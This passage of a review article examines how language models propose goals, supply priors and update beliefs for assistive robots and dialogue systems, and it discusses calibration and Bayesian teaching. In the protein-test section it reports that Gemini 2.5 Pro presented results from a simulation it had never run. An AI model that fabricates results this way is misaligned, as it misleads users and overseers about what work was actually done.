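GPT-5.2's judgement improved on the uniform prior, but the third prior did better, scoring 13.0 per cent above the uniform prior after five questions and 11.3 per cent above it after ten. Much of the improvement over the uniform prior therefore came from ignoring misleading demonstrations rather than from the language model. The test was also easy for GPT-5.2 because, as in the researchers' earlier study, the simulated people did not care about any of the distracting objects.

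A further experiment with twelve people compared the uniform and third priors. Each person tried each prior twice, with and without a message naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The better prior and the message each significantly improved what the robot learned. But the robot had the true list of neglected and irrelevant features, so this experiment did not test GPT-5.2's judgement.

That judgement enters the prior fairly crudely. The system asks GPT-5.2 ten times whether a feature matters and, if most of the replies are no, pulls the feature's weight towards zero in proportion to the share of noes. The pull is therefore less than twice as strong with ten noes as with six, and there is no pull with four.

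Answers can in principle correct a mistake, because the pull is not absolute. But a narrow prior makes questions about a feature that GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed look uninformative, so the robot will seldom ask them. The message makes correction even harder, because the system then assumes that the person considered only the features named in the message. Someone who cared about the dismissed feature could answer every question asked this way without changing the robot's estimate of it.

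## Goals proposed by a model compared with goals listed by a designer

Asking good questions doesn't help if the person's goal is missing from the hypothesis set, so several recent systems use a language model to add goals while the person is talking or acting. These systems have to decide when to add or drop a goal and how much weight to give a new one.

### Proposing and then filtering

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, worked out a method for this as a model of how people guess one another's goals. They used a game called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess it. The blocks in one round could spell between 145 and 807 English words, so checking every word after every move is slow. Their algorithm keeps only a few guesses at a time:

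1. After each move, it proposes new words that would complete the letters stacked so far.
2. It weights each new word by how well the word explains all the moves.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the likelihood of the latest move.
4. It draws a fixed number of guesses at random, favouring those with high weights, and merges duplicates.

Statisticians call this a particle filter, and each guess is a particle. Suppose the player puts an *i* on top of *n* and *k*, which makes "pink" an obvious guess. If the player next puts a *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" becomes improbable, because someone spelling it would have no reason to cover the *p*, but an observer who only completed partial words would keep guessing it.

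The weight in step 2 is

weight(g) = P(g) × P(moves | g) / Q(g)

where Q(g) is the probability that step 1 proposes the word g. In N proposals, g turns up about N × Q(g) times, so its copies have a total weight of about N × P(g) × P(moves | g). Q(g) has cancelled out, and rescaling the totals gives Bayes' rule with the prior P(g). A word gains nothing from being easy to think of.

A hundred people took the observer's role. The algorithm's guesses overlapped with theirs by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals without filtering. Filtering also made the guesses more accurate. When both versions completed the most recent stack and used ten samples, they gave the true word an average probability of 0.18 with filtering and 0.14 without. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) had already used a similar combination, with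 a neural network proposing the goals, for robots that help around the house.

### An assistance game with a growing set of goals

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person has one fixed preference, θ, and the robot knows every value θ could take. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace θ with a set of goals whose number and content can change at every step. They call this an open-universe assistance game. In their example, a shopper first asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake should be vanilla and serve twelve, and later rules out dairy.

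In the original game, a shopper who said "no dairy" could only be revealing a preference they already had, but in the new one they can form that goal during the conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people construct many preferences when asked about them. If so, the robot's questions may partly create the preferences it is trying to learn, and the posterior has no fixed set of preferences to converge on.

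The reward in the new game is the number of current goals that the outcome satisfies, so every goal counts equally. This is a strange choice for some of the paper's own test cases. One simulated shopper is allergic to nuts and likes light, lemony cakes, but a light lemon cake with almonds would score higher than a heavy chocolate cake without nuts.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because the possible goals include anything a person could put into words. GOOD, the dialogue system mentioned earlier, is Ma, Qu and colleagues' approximation, and they don't claim that it is optimal. It doesn't calculate the reward either, but leaves the choice of action to a language model. Each of its hypotheses is a list of up to eight goals, and it repeats four steps:

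1. **Propose.** A language model reads the conversation and the current lists, and writes a few new lists. These can include goals that the person has not mentioned.
2. **Prune.** The model removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. Lists that keep losing in step 3 also go.
3. **Rank.** The model compares pairs of lists and says which better represents what the person wants.
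4. **Act.** A language model chooses actions that serve the lists that rank high enough, or asks about the others.

A placeholder for "something else" always stays among the lists, and the model can prefer it when none of them fits.

The ranking works like a tournament, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The winner of a comparison gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If the model considers both lists equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it considers both equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. GOOD then describes each list's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate:

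α = win points + 1, β = loss points + 1

mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

GOOD acts on a list if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. A list that has won three comparisons and lost none has α = 7 and β = 1, which gives a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012, so it passes. Two wins and no losses give a mean of 0.83, which is too low. A list that has lost once needs eight wins to pass.

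These means are not posterior probabilities and don't have to add up to one. Suppose six lists contradict one another and the model rates the two lists in every pair as equally likely. After its five comparisons, each list has α = 6 and β = 1, which gives a mean of 0.857 and a variance of 0.015. GOOD would treat all six as certain enough to act on, whereas a posterior would give each a probability of one sixth.

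*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system that was closer to Bayes' rule. It had a language model play a person with each candidate goal and calculated how probable the words actually said would be from that person. It then rescaled these likelihoods to add up to one, which amounts to giving every goal the same prior. One hypothesis was a person with no stated goal, and if it explained the words best, the system proposed new goals. For example, if the listed goals were cocoa and noodles, "something refreshing" would be more probable from a person with no stated goal than from someone who wanted either. This checks for a missing hypothesis and serves the same purpose as the reliability estimate of Bobu and colleagues.

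The evidence that tracking goals explicitly helps is mixed. In the 2025 tests, language models played shoppers, owners of household robots and programmers, and other models scored the results. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than a model that read the whole conversation or a summary of it. But GOOD had seven combinations of models and ranking methods, while each baseline had one, so GOOD had more chances to do well. In the 2024 tests, human raters saw no significant advantage in the full system over one that tracked no goals. They did prefer the full system to a version that kept a list of goals but just asked a model which was most likely, so a list of goals with poor weights may be worse than no list.

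### When the right answer is not among the candidates

Ma, Qu and colleagues also tested the ranking separately, using 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the candidates were four rephrasings of each of the five answers, so the right answer was always present. In the other, a model generated ten candidates from the question alone. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked candidate was right. Ranges cover results from two OpenAI models.

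| Method | Right answer guaranteed to be present | Candidates generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise tournament | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Asking which candidate is likeliest | 58.9–63.3 | 32.2–34.4 |
| Asking for a probability for each | 55.6–61.1 | 26.7–33.3 |
| Answering directly, without candidates | – | 36.7 |

The tournament was far better than the other methods when the right answer was among the candidates it was given, but no better when the model had to generate the candidates. The simplest explanation is that the ten generated candidates often didn't include the right answer, so no ranking could have found it. Ma, Qu and colleagues don't report how often the candidates included it, so some of the failures may come from ranking. If the tournament always picked the right answer when it was present, the model generated that answer for only about a third of the questions.

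The perfect score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90 per cent. More importantly, each question has one correct answer that the model either knows or doesn't, so the questions aren't about preferences. The model also has nobody to consult, whereas a shopper can mention a wish that is missing from the list. The test shows how much a ranking depends on its candidates, but not how often a model leaves out what a person wants.

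### The same robot with and without a list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, directly compares open and closed sets of goals. Their system, BALI, helps a person cook. The person states a broad preference, such as something sweet and healthy, then takes turns with the robot. A language model uses the preference and the actions so far to generate a set of dishes the person might be making, and scores how well each fits. The robot plans a few steps ahead and favours actions useful for several of the likely dishes.

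BALI also asks questions when the entropy of its beliefs exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then falls. BALI chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, assuming for simplicity that all answers are equally likely.

The simulated person cooked one of 30 recipes of six types, such as stews, smoothies and parfaits. The researchers matched the recipes by hand to 50 food preferences and ran one simulation for each of the 967 pairs of preferences that had a recipe in common. Recipes took about 23 steps on average. In the open case, the robot had to come up with the possible dishes itself, and in the closed case it had the list of 30. Mistakes are steps beyond those the recipe needed. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of time steps at which the robot's best guess was right, and top-3 accuracy is the percentage at which any of its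 three best guesses was right.

| System | Goals | Mistakes | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Open | 13.44 | 56.7 | 89.8 |
| GOOD | Listed | 4.98 | 49.1 | 82.1 |
| BALI, no questions | Open | 4.90 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| BALI, no questions | Listed | 1.92 | 62.5 | 88.9 |
| BALI with questions | Open | 4.10 | 75.2 | 98.8 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | Open | 3.12 | 78.9 | 98.9 |
| BALI with questions | Listed | 1.64 | 64.0 | 90.3 |

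When BALI can ask questions, it appears to identify the person's goal more accurately without the list of possible goals than with it. This would be surprising, because the list always contained the right recipe and ruled out everything else. A difference in scoring could explain it. With the list, a guess either is or isn't the right entry. Without it, the guess is a phrase in the model's own words, and someone has to decide whether it matches the recipe. The paper doesn't say how this was done. If "fruit parfait" counted as correct for any fruit parfait recipe, the test was easier without the list. GOOD's accuracy and both systems' top-3 accuracy were also higher without the list, which fits this explanation.

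Another reported figure conflicts with the accuracies for the open case. With questions, BALI supposedly made its last wrong guess only 6 or 7 per cent of the way through the interaction. If every later guess was right, its top-1 accuracy should have been at least 93 per cent, rather than the reported 75 or 79.

Mistakes are a safer basis for comparison because they don't depend on how anyone words a goal. The robot made clearly fewer mistakes with the list, whether or not it could ask questions. When it also had 10,000 recorded ways of cooking each recipe and could ask questions, it made none. A designer who lists the goals in advance can also collect data like this on how people pursue them, which improves the likelihoods.

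But the experiment gave the designer the best possible case, because the list included every dish that people cooked. A rough calculation shows how many omissions would cancel the advantage. Suppose the robot with the list makes 13 mistakes whenever the person's dish is missing from it, about as many as a small language model made in the open case when it chose each action directly. If the list misses a fraction m of the dishes that people want, the robot makes 1.92(1 − m) + 13m mistakes on average, which reaches BALI's 4.90 when m is about 0.27. With questions and the same small model, the figure is about 0.22. A list of recipes for a known kitchen might well miss a smaller share than that, while a list of everything people might want from a household robot would probably miss at least that share, though nobody has measured either.

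### Proposals from a language model, evidence from a joystick

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's goal from how they steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot adds some movement towards the most probable goal. The system is a particle filter whose particles are goals such as Open(Oven). A language model proposes these goals from a description of the scene and a record of which goals the person has already completed or rejected.

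The system samples many proposals independently and groups those that mean the same thing. It decides when it has enough with the Good–Turing estimate:

coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals proposed only once. The result estimates the chance that the next proposal will repeat a goal already seen. When this estimate reaches 0.95, the system stops, drops the goals proposed only once, and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.

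Suppose that, of 40 proposals, 24 are to open the oven, 10 to pick up the sponge, 4 to pour coffee, 1 to throw the mustard and 1 to push the microwave. Coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. The two goals proposed only once drop out, and the other three start with weights of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

This coverage measures how much of what the model tends to propose is in the set, not how much of what people tend to want. The estimate can be 1 even if the person wants to water a plant and the model never proposes it. The rule can also stop after only two proposals. If they agree, f₁ is 0 and coverage is 1, so the set contains a single goal unless the program requires a minimum number of proposals. With the proportions in the example, the first two proposals would agree about 43 per cent of the time.

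The joystick then provides the likelihood:

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β (sim + 1))

where sim is 1 if the person pushes in the direction in which the robot would move for that goal, 0 if they push at right angles to it, and −1 if they push the opposite way. The robot helps only when a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and even then the combined command is nine-tenths the person's and one-tenth the robot's. No weight can exceed 0.95, which leaves room for the other goals to recover.

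If a push has a negative similarity to every goal, the robot returns full control to the person, and the language model uses that information in its next proposals. This protects the person when their goal is missing from the set, but the protection weakens as the set grows. With goals in three evenly spaced directions on a table, any push across the table is within 60 degrees of one of them, so its similarity to that goal is at least 0.5. The check would therefore never detect that someone was reaching for an unlisted object between two listed ones. Bobu and colleagues found the same trade-off in their test for missing hypotheses.

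Twelve people tried Fu and colleagues' system on tabletop tasks, along with the joystick without help and two other assistance systems: CASPER, which uses a model to guess the goal and then takes over, and SAPS, in which users say their goal aloud. Eleven preferred Fu and colleagues' system, and the other preferred the plain joystick. In a scene for which the robot had no ready-made skills, all the participants completed the tasks by their third attempt with the new system, while the success rate with SAPS was roughly 67 per cent.

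With the system, people succeeded about as often and took about as long as with the plain joystick, but they spent less time steering. The improvement over three attempts came largely from new skills, which the language model wrote after seeing how each person had done the task. Fu and colleagues also report that their system predicted goals more accurately than CASPER, though both used the same language model. But the study didn't test a version with a designer's list of goals or equal starting weights, so it doesn't show whether the model's proposals or their frequencies were better.

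### Is the frequency of a proposal a probability of wanting?

A starting weight of 0.63 for opening the oven means that 63 per cent of the remaining proposals were for that goal. The filter treats this as a 63 per cent probability that the person wants the oven open. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' notation, the weights after the first push are proportional to Q(g) × P(push | g), where Q(g) is the probability that the model proposes goal g. This agrees with Bayes' rule only if Q(g) equals P(g), the probability that the person has that goal. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar filter for inferring what characters in a story are thinking. A language model generates the hypotheses and likelihood scores determine their weights, so the proposals act as the prior there too.

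Q is probably related to P, since a model trained on a lot of text about kitchens will propose opening an oven more often than pushing a microwave. But Q also depends on the prompt. Asking for plausible goals would give different frequencies from asking for varied goals, even for the same person in the same kitchen. Q also depends on how the system groups goals. If it counts "clean the plate" and "clean the cup" separately, each starts with a lower weight than a single goal of washing up would have, although the person's wishes are the same.

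The model's training affects Q too. Post-training tends to make a model's probabilities less reliable, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also reports. In Choudhury and colleagues' guessing game, the model kept proposing the same few famous people. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of Q more precise but doesn't bring Q closer to P, because the samples share the model's errors.

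Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that how often people write a word can be a poor guide to how likely they think it is to be someone's goal. When they used ordinary English word frequencies as P(g), their model matched people's guesses poorly. It matched much better after they flattened the frequencies with a temperature of 4. In the usual form of this adjustment, a word that is 10,000 times as common as another becomes only ten times as probable. They concluded that people expect a much broader range of words in a word game than in everyday text. They compared the model with observers' guesses, not with how often players choose each word, so the result doesn't show that the flattened prior is calibrated.

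Dividing by Q, as their filter does, removes the influence of proposal frequency but requires a separate source for P. Word games have dictionaries and frequency tables, and GUIDE could draw on a survey of investors, but no such data exist for what people want to do next in their own kitchens. A system could ask the language model for P as well, but P would then be just another estimate from the same model. Giving each proposed goal the same weight, as BED-LLM does, avoids treating frequencies as probabilities, but it treats throwing the mustard as being as likely a goal as opening the oven.

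The choice matters less when evidence is plentiful. Suppose β is 1 and the person pushes straight towards the coffee pot, at right angles to the oven. Each update then multiplies the odds of coffee against the oven by about 2.7, so coffee is ahead after two updates even though it started six times less probable. A joystick supplies such evidence continually, while a conversation supplies it far more slowly. But if the filter dropped a goal because only one proposal named it, that goal has no weight, and further pushes cannot make it more probable. It returns only if the model proposes it again. *AutoToM* also removes hypotheses, but it removes those that explain the evidence badly, so the removal at least reflects information about the person.

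### Calibration

The tests of GOOD, BALI and the filter from Fu and colleagues measure whether the system's best guess was right or whether its help was useful, but not whether the weights are calibrated. Yet all three systems use such weights to decide when to act, and BALI also uses them to decide when to ask.

*EarlyCommit* (2026) checks this, but for a closed set. Its robot starts to act on an instruction before the speaker has finished, as soon as one of the objects in front of it is probable enough. On wording unlike its training data, probabilities above 0.9 averaged 0.98, but the robot was right in only 92 to 95 per cent of those cases. The researchers tried to correct the probabilities with a single adjustment. Fitting it to familiar wording made the robot more confident and tripled its wrong choices on unfamiliar wording. Fitting it to a separate set of instructions reduced the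 calibration error on unfamiliar wording from 0.070 to 0.026, but the robot then chose early and correctly 6 percentage points less often.

Another approach is to guarantee that a set of options includes the right one, without requiring accurate probabilities for each option. *Introspective Planning* (2024) does this with conformal prediction. The robot's language model generates several interpretations of a request and scores them. The system uses past requests with known answers to set a threshold, so that the options above it include the right one as often as the designer requires, say 90 per cent of the time. If several options remain, the robot can ask for clarification. The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the past ones. The model must also generate the right interpretation often enough. If it is missing for one request in five, no threshold can reach 90 per cent, unless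 "none of these" counts as an option.

Both methods need examples in which someone has marked the right answer. This is easy when the person means one of five objects on a table. With open-ended goals, someone must first decide whether "a light dessert" counts as correct for a person who wanted lemon drizzle cake. A looser rule for what counts as correct would make the same probabilities look better calibrated.

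## Whether language models revise their guesses as evidence arrives

A poor prior does little harm if the system revises it correctly as evidence comes in. At the desk, this revision was ordinary arithmetic. Many assistants leave this step to the language model too, which simply reads the conversation and makes a recommendation. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how well models make these revisions in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

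### The flight task

They used the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later took up. Each simulated traveller has four hidden weights, for departure time, duration, stops and price, and each weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Excluding the traveller who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers. In each of the five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller chose. After every round, the researchers also tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without revealing the answers.

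With only 624 possible travellers, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues' program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating them all as equally probable, then eliminates those who would have chosen a different flight. It recommends the flight that scores best under the average weights of the remaining travellers. If the first three flights differ only in price and the traveller takes the cheapest, the program eliminates the 250 travellers who prefer high prices, and the average price weight among the other 374 is about −0.5. Most sets of flights differ in several features at once, so one choice usually gives less information about any single weight.

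The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations. Random guessing would score 33.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

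Most of the models hardly improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, but after five rounds it did only as well as the Bayesian Assistant had done after one. The 720 people, who each advised one of 48 simulated travellers, improved significantly but stayed far below the Bayesian Assistant.

Qiu and colleagues tried several remedies on Gemma 2 9B. They asked it to think step by step, described the flights in plain numbers, extended the conversation to 30 rounds, and switched to the base model. Accuracy stayed between 36 and 39 per cent.

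### Knowing the traveller and choosing the flight

A bad recommendation can come from a bad estimate of the traveller's preferences or from bad use of a good estimate. To separate the two, the researchers asked each model to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, with probabilities for the ratings. They then used the Bayesian Assistant's rule to calculate a recommendation from those probabilities. This raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after five rounds from 37 to 48 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51 to 57, though Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 37 to 34. For most of the models, therefore, the ratings contained information about the traveller that the models' own recommendations did not fully use.

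In another test, Gemma's prompt included a description of the Bayesian Assistant's posterior. Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38 per cent of the time, while applying the rule to its stated beliefs would have been right 62 per cent of the time. Gemma had a good description of what the traveller wanted but often failed to choose the flight that matched it.

Gemma's accuracy also dropped by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a traveller's weights and its initial guess. Most travellers were between 0 and 2 units away. Distance from the Bayesian Assistant's own starting point made almost no difference to its accuracy. A model that hardly revises its initial guess is therefore less accurate for people with unusual preferences.

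Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Most wanted cheap flights, as a language model would predict, and the models did well from the start but didn't improve. When the researchers scored the recommendations against the preferences people had first stated, the original Gemma began ahead of the other systems because its prior was good, but it became less accurate as it was given more choices because it handled the evidence badly.

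### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

The researchers next trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated traveller. In one version, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Qiu and colleagues call training on the second version Bayesian teaching. The training used only flights, but the table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds for flights, hotels and a simulated shop with real products.

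| Task and model | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
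| Shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Models learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the right answers. After one round nobody could know the right flight, so a model trained on right answers has to imitate knowledge that the conversation doesn't contain. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses show what the evidence supports so far. Random mistakes don't have this effect, and Gemma reached only 45 per cent when the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the right answers with random wrong ones.

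The teacher's prior affected Gemma's score. Gemma reached 76 per cent when its teacher started with equal probabilities, which matched how the researchers had generated the travellers. It reached 71 per cent when the teacher started from Gemma's own prior, and 66 per cent when the teacher started from the opposite of that prior.

All 624 kinds of traveller appeared in the training examples, so the flight results show that the models could handle new flights but not whether they could handle new kinds of people. The shopping results are better evidence of a general skill. The range of possible shopping goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, is too large for an exact Bayesian program. Models trained directly on shopping conversations still did better, at 81 to 84 per cent.

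Tsvilodub and colleagues used simple statistical models to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from the middle layers of trained versions of Gemma. The estimates were more accurate after Bayesian teaching than after training on right answers. The model with Bayesian teaching recommended about as well as its internal beliefs allowed, while the model trained on right answers left some of the information in its beliefs unused. Copying beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model into the other improved its recommendations, but they remained worse. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to improve both the model's estimate of the traveller and its use of that estimate.

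### Newer models and exact posteriors

None of the models in the flight study had been trained to write out long reasoning before answering, and Qiu and colleagues left open how models with that training would do. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters over many turns and found that larger models accumulate evidence better, but that their updates only occasionally match the Bayesian posterior.

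Reasoning makes a larger difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first checked whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. If they aren't, they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, gave anyone else 55 per cent. A person who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.05 and always get back 1. The model also assigned a higher probability to Nvidia's share price closing below $140 than to it closing below $150, even though any price below $140 is also below $150.

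The third check was whether two wordings of the same question got the same probability. When each question had its own chat, the three models tested failed more than half the scenarios on almost every check. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one in 10 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B failed one in 30. The checks count even a discrepancy of one percentage point as a failure, and random variation between answers can cause that. A model can also match its earlier answers when they are in the same chat. But any system that queries a model about each hypothesis in a separate call, or about two at a time as GOOD does, can't assume that the answers are consistent with each other.

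For the main test, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and laboratory measurements. The prompt gave the prior and the exact distribution of every measurement for every protein, so the correct posterior was known. One example had four equally probable proteins. The likelihood of the measured value was 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for the second and practically zero for the other two. Bayes' rule gives

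0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967

for the first protein and 0.033 for the second. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It picked the right protein but treated evidence of about 29 to 1 as if it were less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the correct probabilities.

The full test showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own measurements. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In an animal-guessing game, it was also mostly consistent, for up to ten questions, with a posterior calculated from its own likelihoods.

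A harder version of the protein test had no formula for the likelihoods, so the solver had to simulate them. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but in one example it could not run code and reported results from a simulation it had not run. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it gave zero to that protein and to another whose correct probability was 0.16. No later measurement could have raised those probabilities above zero. When it could run Python, it wrote a sound simulation and came within 0.015 of the correct probability for every protein.

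Filbry and colleagues also repeated the original comparison for BED-LLM, a method in which an outside program keeps the list of hypotheses and calculates which question to ask. With three recent reasoning models, a prompt describing the procedure worked as well as the program. They conclude that researchers must reconsider which steps the model should do and which the program should do with each generation of models.

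### Which step to leave to the model

The protein test supplied the likelihoods, and the animal test treated the model's own likelihoods as correct. Someone building a household robot has no table of how often people who want papers filed put one back, so the model has to estimate such likelihoods. Gelpí and colleagues call their version of this approach LLM-augmented inverse planning. In the restaurant task, they compared four ways of dividing the work. In the first two, the model estimates the likelihoods for each hypothesis in a separate call, and the posterior is then computed either outside the model or by the model itself. In the third, the model performs all these steps in response to one prompt. In the fourth, it just thinks step by step. The table shows the correlation between the resulting probabilities and those of an exact Bayesian model over ten routes, where 1 is perfect correlation.

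| Model | Separate likelihoods, outside arithmetic | Separate likelihoods, model computes posterior | All steps in one prompt | Step-by-step thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4o didn't need the arithmetic done outside the model, but it still did far better when it had to consider what a person would do under each hypothesis about their tastes.

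In one scripted example, Carol wants to find out Alice's favourite food and sees her eat four times. Alice chooses Thai food once. The other times, she eats something else because of the circumstances, such as plain food when she is ill. Asked directly, the model gave a 62 per cent probability to explanations such as a taste for comfort food or cheap meals, and 5 per cent to Thai and Indian food, Alice's real favourites. When the likelihoods were estimated separately, Thai and Indian food got 37 per cent. A sick person will probably eat something plain whatever food they like best, so the plain meal is weak evidence of Alice's tastes.

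A robot coordination system from August 2026 has the same structure. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a person and a robot build a block structure together, and each sees only their own side of the target. GPT-5.4 nano scores how well the person's moves fit each of four possible targets, and the system uses these scores as likelihoods. Five people took an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 without it, but a trial this small is weak evidence. As the formulas are written, each score covers the person's whole history of moves, and the system multiplies it by a probability that already reflects the earlier moves, so those moves would count twice even if the arithmetic were correct.

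The model is most useful for proposing hypotheses and estimating likelihoods, because no simpler program can do either for open-ended goals. Ordinary code should update the probabilities. Reasoning models can now do this too, but they often write thousands of words rechecking a correct posterior. Filbry and colleagues, who want less rigid external programs, would still keep an explicit record of the probabilities so that people can inspect them and the model stays consistent between conversations.

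Current reasoning models could therefore probably get past the plateau in the flight study. They could write and run the few lines of code needed for the exact solution, though Qiu and colleagues' experiments don't test this. But current models don't always wait for evidence. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, the choices GPT-5.5 recorded in its first reply earned 36.8 per cent of the available credit, while those it recorded later earned 94.5 per cent.

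Computing the update more accurately also doesn't correct a wrong likelihood. The 500 human travellers chose the flight that best fitted their stated preferences only about 60 per cent of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that people always choose the best flight, so a single inconsistent choice permanently eliminates the weights a person stated. Qiu and colleagues found that the models trained on the Assistant's guesses predicted these people's choices better than the Assistant did. A likelihood that allows for mistakes, like Ramachandran and Amir's, would not have eliminated those weights.

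## How accurate and how calibrated elicited priors are

The most careful tests of language models as priors come from statistics, where the unknowns are facts about houses, patients or companies rather than people's preferences. Many of these tests use linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a house's price from a weighted sum of features such as floor area and age. Statisticians call the weights coefficients. OPEN used the same kind of model for news readers, with features of articles. A statistician with thousands of sales records can estimate the coefficients closely and compare a language model's guesses with them, but nobody has that many records of what one person wants from a household robot.

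An elicited prior for a number combines a best guess with a measure of how far off that guess might be, and either can be good while the other is bad.

### Ranges that are too narrow

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of eleven models with 400 questions, such as what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true figure, which the researchers calculated from personality tests, health surveys and job data. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the true figure only 9 to 44 per cent of the time.

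Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5's ranges containing the correct answer 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider, but they did not contain the answer significantly more often. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found the same overconfidence in rough numerical estimates, where 99 per cent confidence ranges contained the answer 65 per cent of the time.

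The models' best guesses were more useful than their ranges. On personality questions, 88.9 per cent of the best guesses were closer to the truth than a flat guess of 50 per cent. On questions from an American health survey, only 60.9 per cent were, because the models guessed far too low, with a median guess of 18 per cent against a true median of 40.3 per cent.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured how many real observations a model's prior is worth. Models estimated averages for randomly chosen groups, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Overall, the priors were worth about five observations. OpenAI's o4-mini guessed better than an estimate from five real cases on 74 per cent of the health questions, 51 per cent of the company finance questions and 37 per cent of the job questions. In all three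 areas, combining its prior with the five cases gave a better estimate than combining a nearly flat prior with them about 70 per cent of the time. With 30 cases, this advantage disappeared for health but remained for company finance and jobs.

Renda and colleagues found that models tended to guess too high, including on questions from the same health survey that Hobor and colleagues used. The two sets of questions differed, so both results can be right, but no fixed correction to the guesses would suit both sets.

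Anyone who has some questions with known answers can at least correct the width of the ranges with conformal prediction, the method that *Introspective Planning* applies to a robot's options. Hobor and colleagues divided each guess's error by the width of its range, and found the value q that about 95 per cent of these ratios did not exceed. The corrected range is

guess ± q × (width of the original range)

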